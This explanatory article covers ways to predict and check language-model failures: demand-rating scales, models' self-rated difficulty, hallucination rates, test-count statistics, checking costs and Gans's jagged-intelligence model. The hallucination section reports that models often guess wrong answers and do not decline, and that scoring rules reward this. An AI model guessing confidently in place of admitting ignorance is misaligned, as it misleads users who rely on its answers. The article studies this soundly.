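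The method rates each question on 18 scales that run from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's beliefs, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how much work it requires. A question about where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away may rate 4 for understanding beliefs and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A nineteenth number measures how hard the answer is to guess. A language model rates the questions using written descriptions and examples of each level.

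The researchers rated the demands of 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on several scales and gave the questions to 15 models. They defined a model's ability on a scale as the level of demand at which it gets half of the questions right. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the question demands 4 on the second scale and the model's ability there is 2.

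Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program for each model to estimate, from a question's 19 ratings, the chance that the model would answer it correctly. They measured how often the program gave a higher chance to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Random guessing would score 0.5, and so would using the model's average accuracy as the estimate for every question.

| Questions to predict | Score |
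|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 |
| Questions from unfamiliar tasks | 0.81 |
| Questions from unfamiliar benchmarks | 0.75 |

A version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks, but it scored 0.79 on unfamiliar tasks and dropped sharply on unfamiliar benchmarks. The ratings evidently capture something that carries over to new material. Still, a score of 0.75 means the program put one pair in four in the wrong order. Its predictions also got worse on unfamiliar benchmarks, mainly for reasoning models, which are now the most widely used type for hard work. Zhou and colleagues attribute much of the drop to gaps in their data, including a shortage of very hard questions. The most accurate of the 15 models was OpenAI's o1, which is now out of date, so the figures may not apply to current systems.

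Because the scales are based on human abilities, they may also miss weaknesses that people don't have. None of the 18 measures whether a question requires access to the letters inside a token, which was crucial in GPT-3's word puzzles. GPT-3 failed at nearly all puzzles that required reversing a string such as "stcejbo", but solved most of those that required removing inserted punctuation, as in "o.b!j/e.c!t/s". The two kinds of puzzle would presumably get similar ratings on every scale except the one for how unusual a question is.

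### Asking the model how hard a problem is

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., Anthropic, 2022) found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format, so when a model gave its answers a probability of 80%, about 80% of them were right. The researchers also trained models to predict whether they would know an answer, but these predictions were less well calibrated on new kinds of task.

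*Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tested the judgment of 38 models on 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems. Each model answered every problem with and without a red herring, an added passage that looked relevant but did not change the answer. The red herring lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points, and reasoning models were not detectably less affected than other models. In separate sessions, the models rated each problem's difficulty from 1 to 10 without solving it. The table divides the results by each model's own rating of the version without the red herring.

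| Model's own rating | Correct, clean version | Correct, with red herring | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0–4.0 | 66.6% | 49.0% | 17.6 points |
| 4.2–6.5 | 67.7% | 53.4% | 14.3 points |
| 6.6–7.5 | 59.4% | 49.1% | 10.2 points |
| 7.6–9.5 | 38.1% | 32.0% | 6.1 points |

The difficulty ratings identified the hardest problems but barely distinguished among the rest. Their correlation with accuracy was −0.185, so they account for only about 3% of the variation in accuracy. A difficulty rating doesn't quite measure confidence, since a model could rightly call a problem hard and still expect to solve it. But using the ratings to decide which answers to check would have worked little better than choosing at random, except on the problems with the highest ratings.

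The red herring did the most harm on problems the models rated as easy, but this pattern is partly an artifact. Even without the red herring, the models never answered correctly in 42% of model-problem pairs in the hardest group and 14% in the easiest, so accuracy on those pairs could not fall. Dividing each drop in accuracy by the accuracy without the red herring adjusts for this. By that measure, the models lost 26% of their correct answers in the easiest group and 16% in the hardest. When Akimitsu kept only the pairs in which the model solved the problem at least half the time, the remaining trend was not statistically significant.

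Asking the same question several times would not have exposed most of these errors either. The models answered about as consistently over five tries with the red herring as without it. Akimitsu used a setting that minimizes random variation between tries, so more varied sampling might reveal more disagreement.

### How often a model guesses

When a model declines to answer a question, the user can see that it failed. *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, uses 6,000 factual questions in six fields to measure what the company calls the hallucination rate. This is the share of wrong answers among all failures, including questions the model declined to answer.

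Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a hallucination rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November, at its highest effort setting, and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper model released with it. Astra also had the second-highest accuracy on the same benchmark, behind Claude Fable 5.2, so knowing more facts does not necessarily make a model less likely to guess when it lacks one. Some newer models do guess less. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives fewer hallucinations as one reason the Google model gained on Artificial Analysis' general index.

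The rate differs from the share of a model's answers that are wrong, which also depends on how much the model knows. The table shows three invented models with different accuracy on 6,000 questions.

| Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 59% | 3,600 | 1,416 | 984 | 28% |
| 60% | 4% | 3,600 | 96 | 2,304 | 3% |
| 5% | 1% | 300 | 57 | 5,643 | 16% |

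The third model has the lowest rate, but it rarely answers, and its answers are wrong far more often than the second model's. This case is realistic. In one ranking by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

Other figures called "hallucination rate" may measure something else. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2%, then 2% later the same day. The change of model alone can't explain the gap between those figures and the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, so the two companies presumably use different questions or definitions.

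The way developers test models may encourage guessing. Artificial Analysis (2025) points out that answering every question can't lower a model's score if a wrong answer scores no worse than declining. Suppose a guess has a 10% chance of being right. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one earns nothing, guessing gains 0.1 points on average. If a wrong answer loses a point, guessing loses 0.8 points on average.

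### Trial runs on the intended task

Testing a model on the job it will do avoids having to infer one ability from another. The number of tests needed depends on how rare the failures have to be. If a model fails with probability p, and the tests are independent, it passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that would still give a clean record at least 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound:

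(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Three hundred tests without a failure support the claim that a model fails less than 1% of the time. With one failure, the same claim requires about 470 tests, and with two, about 630. Ten tests without a failure, which is more than many people run before they start relying on a model, are compatible with a failure rate of one in four.

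The calculation assumes someone recognizes every failure. If the checker catches only half of them, 300 tests with no detected failures support a bound of 2%. It also assumes the tester did not keep trying prompts until one passed. If a team tries 20 prompts that each fail 1% of the time, there is a 63% chance that at least one will pass all 300 tests.

Errors in Humanity's First Exam and DELEGATE-52 were concentrated in certain questions and documents, so repeated runs on the same document may all succeed or all fail. Ten runs on each of 30 documents therefore don't count as 300 independent tests. Repeating runs helps find random slips but reveals little about how a model will do on other documents.

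The tests also have to resemble the work the model will do. If 2% of a company's invoices have an unusual layout that the model always misreads, a test set without that layout will show none of those errors. Even a small change to the text can matter. The red herrings in the economics exam added a median of 37 words to problems with a median length of 226 words.

Longer tasks need to be tested separately. Mineault and colleagues cite a finding that Anthropic's Mythos completes half of the coding tasks that take a person 16 hours. If its risk of failure were constant throughout a task, it would complete 80% of tasks that take a person about 5 hours. But they estimate that, for models from GPT-4 to Mythos, the tasks a model completes 80% of the time are only about a fifth as long as those it completes half the time. For Mythos, that would be about 3 hours, so assuming a constant risk overestimates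 its success on the shorter tasks.

A new version of a model can fail at tasks the previous version handled well, so each version needs its own tests. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol scored two points higher than GPT-6.1 Sol on its general index but 14 points lower on a test of answering questions about software. According to Artificial Analysis, the newer model was more likely to leave key facts out of its answers. A user who switched versions because of the better overall score could have gotten worse answers on that task. Changes to the prompt or to the model's tools also require new tests.

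Rare but severe errors are the hardest to rule out by testing. A model that handles 10,000 documents a month could pass 300 tests without a failure and still make nearly 100 mistakes every month. That may be acceptable if most are misplaced commas, but one payment to the wrong account could cost more than all the other mistakes combined. Showing that such an error happens less than once in 100,000 documents would take about 300,000 tests without a failure. For errors this serious, it is usually more practical to restrict what the model can do, for example by requiring a person to approve every payment.

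### When checking costs less than doing the work

Checking every result makes it less important to predict failures, but it saves time only if checking is cheap enough. Suppose a job takes a person D minutes, the model fails a share f of the time, and a check takes C minutes and catches every failure. If the person redoes each failed job, using the model saves time when

C + f × D < D, or C < (1 − f) × D.

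Using a model for a 30-minute job that it gets wrong 10% of the time saves time only if checking its work takes less than 27 minutes. If the check misses one error in five, and each missed error takes 10 hours to fix later, missed errors add an average of 12 minutes per job and lower the limit to about 16 minutes. Both limits assume that a person doing the job alone would make no mistakes.

The effort needed to check a model's work depends little on how impressive the task is. When a model corrects one sentence, a comparison tool can immediately show whether it changed anything else. If the model reorganizes the whole document, nearly every line will look different, so the tool will help much less.

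Reading a model's explanation is a poor substitute for checking its answer independently. When Akimitsu asked for explanations, the final answer followed from the reasoning shown in 85.9% of responses to problems without a red herring and 84.6% of responses to problems with one. But the share of responses whose reasoning matched the correct solution fell from 57.9% to 45.9% when a red herring was present. A reader who looked only for contradictions between the reasoning and the answer would have noticed almost none of the extra errors. To find them, the reader would need the correct answer or a separate attempt at the problem.

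A user who can't check every result can check a random sample each month. If 300 sampled results contain no errors, the 3/n rule gives the same 1% bound for that month's work. Because the sample comes from real work, it can reveal changes in the documents or the model that a test before launch can't, although some of the resulting errors will already have reached people.

### How a good average can hide poor usability

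In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) uses the example of a bridge to explain why a model with good average quality may still be hard to use. The bridge rests on pylons, which represent things the model knows. Its spans are alternately 2 and 8 meters long, and longer spans are less safe. The average span is 5 meters, so someone who accepts spans of up to 6 meters might think the bridge is safe. But 80% of the distance across the bridge is on the long spans, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 meters, which is above the 6-meter limit.

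A larger model can make fewer errors overall and still have relative weak spots as pronounced as before. Similarly, if a bridge has equal numbers of 2-meter and 8-meter spans, doubling the number of pylons can shorten them to 1 and 4 meters. The bridge is safer, but 80% of its length is still made up of the longer spans.

The full model places tasks along a line, with known answers at random points. Between two points, the system estimates the answer from the known answers on either side, and its expected error is largest in the middle of the gap. A user gets 1 from a perfect answer, minus an amount that grows with the error, and 0 from not using the system. The results depend on one number, R, which is proportional to both the density of known answers and the user's tolerance for error. Low stakes or easy checking increase that tolerance. Someone who can't tell good answers from bad has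 to use the system for every task or not at all, and gains 1 − 1/R on average by using it. The last column below, calculated from Gans's formula, is for a user who can see where the system is reliable and avoids it elsewhere.

| R | Average gain from using it for everything | Average gain from using it only where it helps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.00 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

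At R = 1, someone who uses the system for everything gets no benefit, while someone who knows where it works gets about a third of the greatest possible benefit. At R = 2, knowing where it works adds only 0.05, because the system is already good enough to use on most tasks. Knowing where a model fails is therefore most useful when the model is close to being good enough to use everywhere.

The bridge example exaggerates the problem for some benchmarks. It compares an average that counts each span once with the experience of a walker, who spends longer on the long spans. A benchmark that samples questions in proportion to what users ask would give the walker's figure of 6.8 meters directly. Users' questions may also cluster around well-known subjects, where the spans are short, and users would then fare better than Gans's model predicts. But even a benchmark that matched users' questions perfectly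 would give only an average, and the walker would still not know which span came next. Gans also shows that learning this from experience can be slow, especially when tasks differ in many ways.
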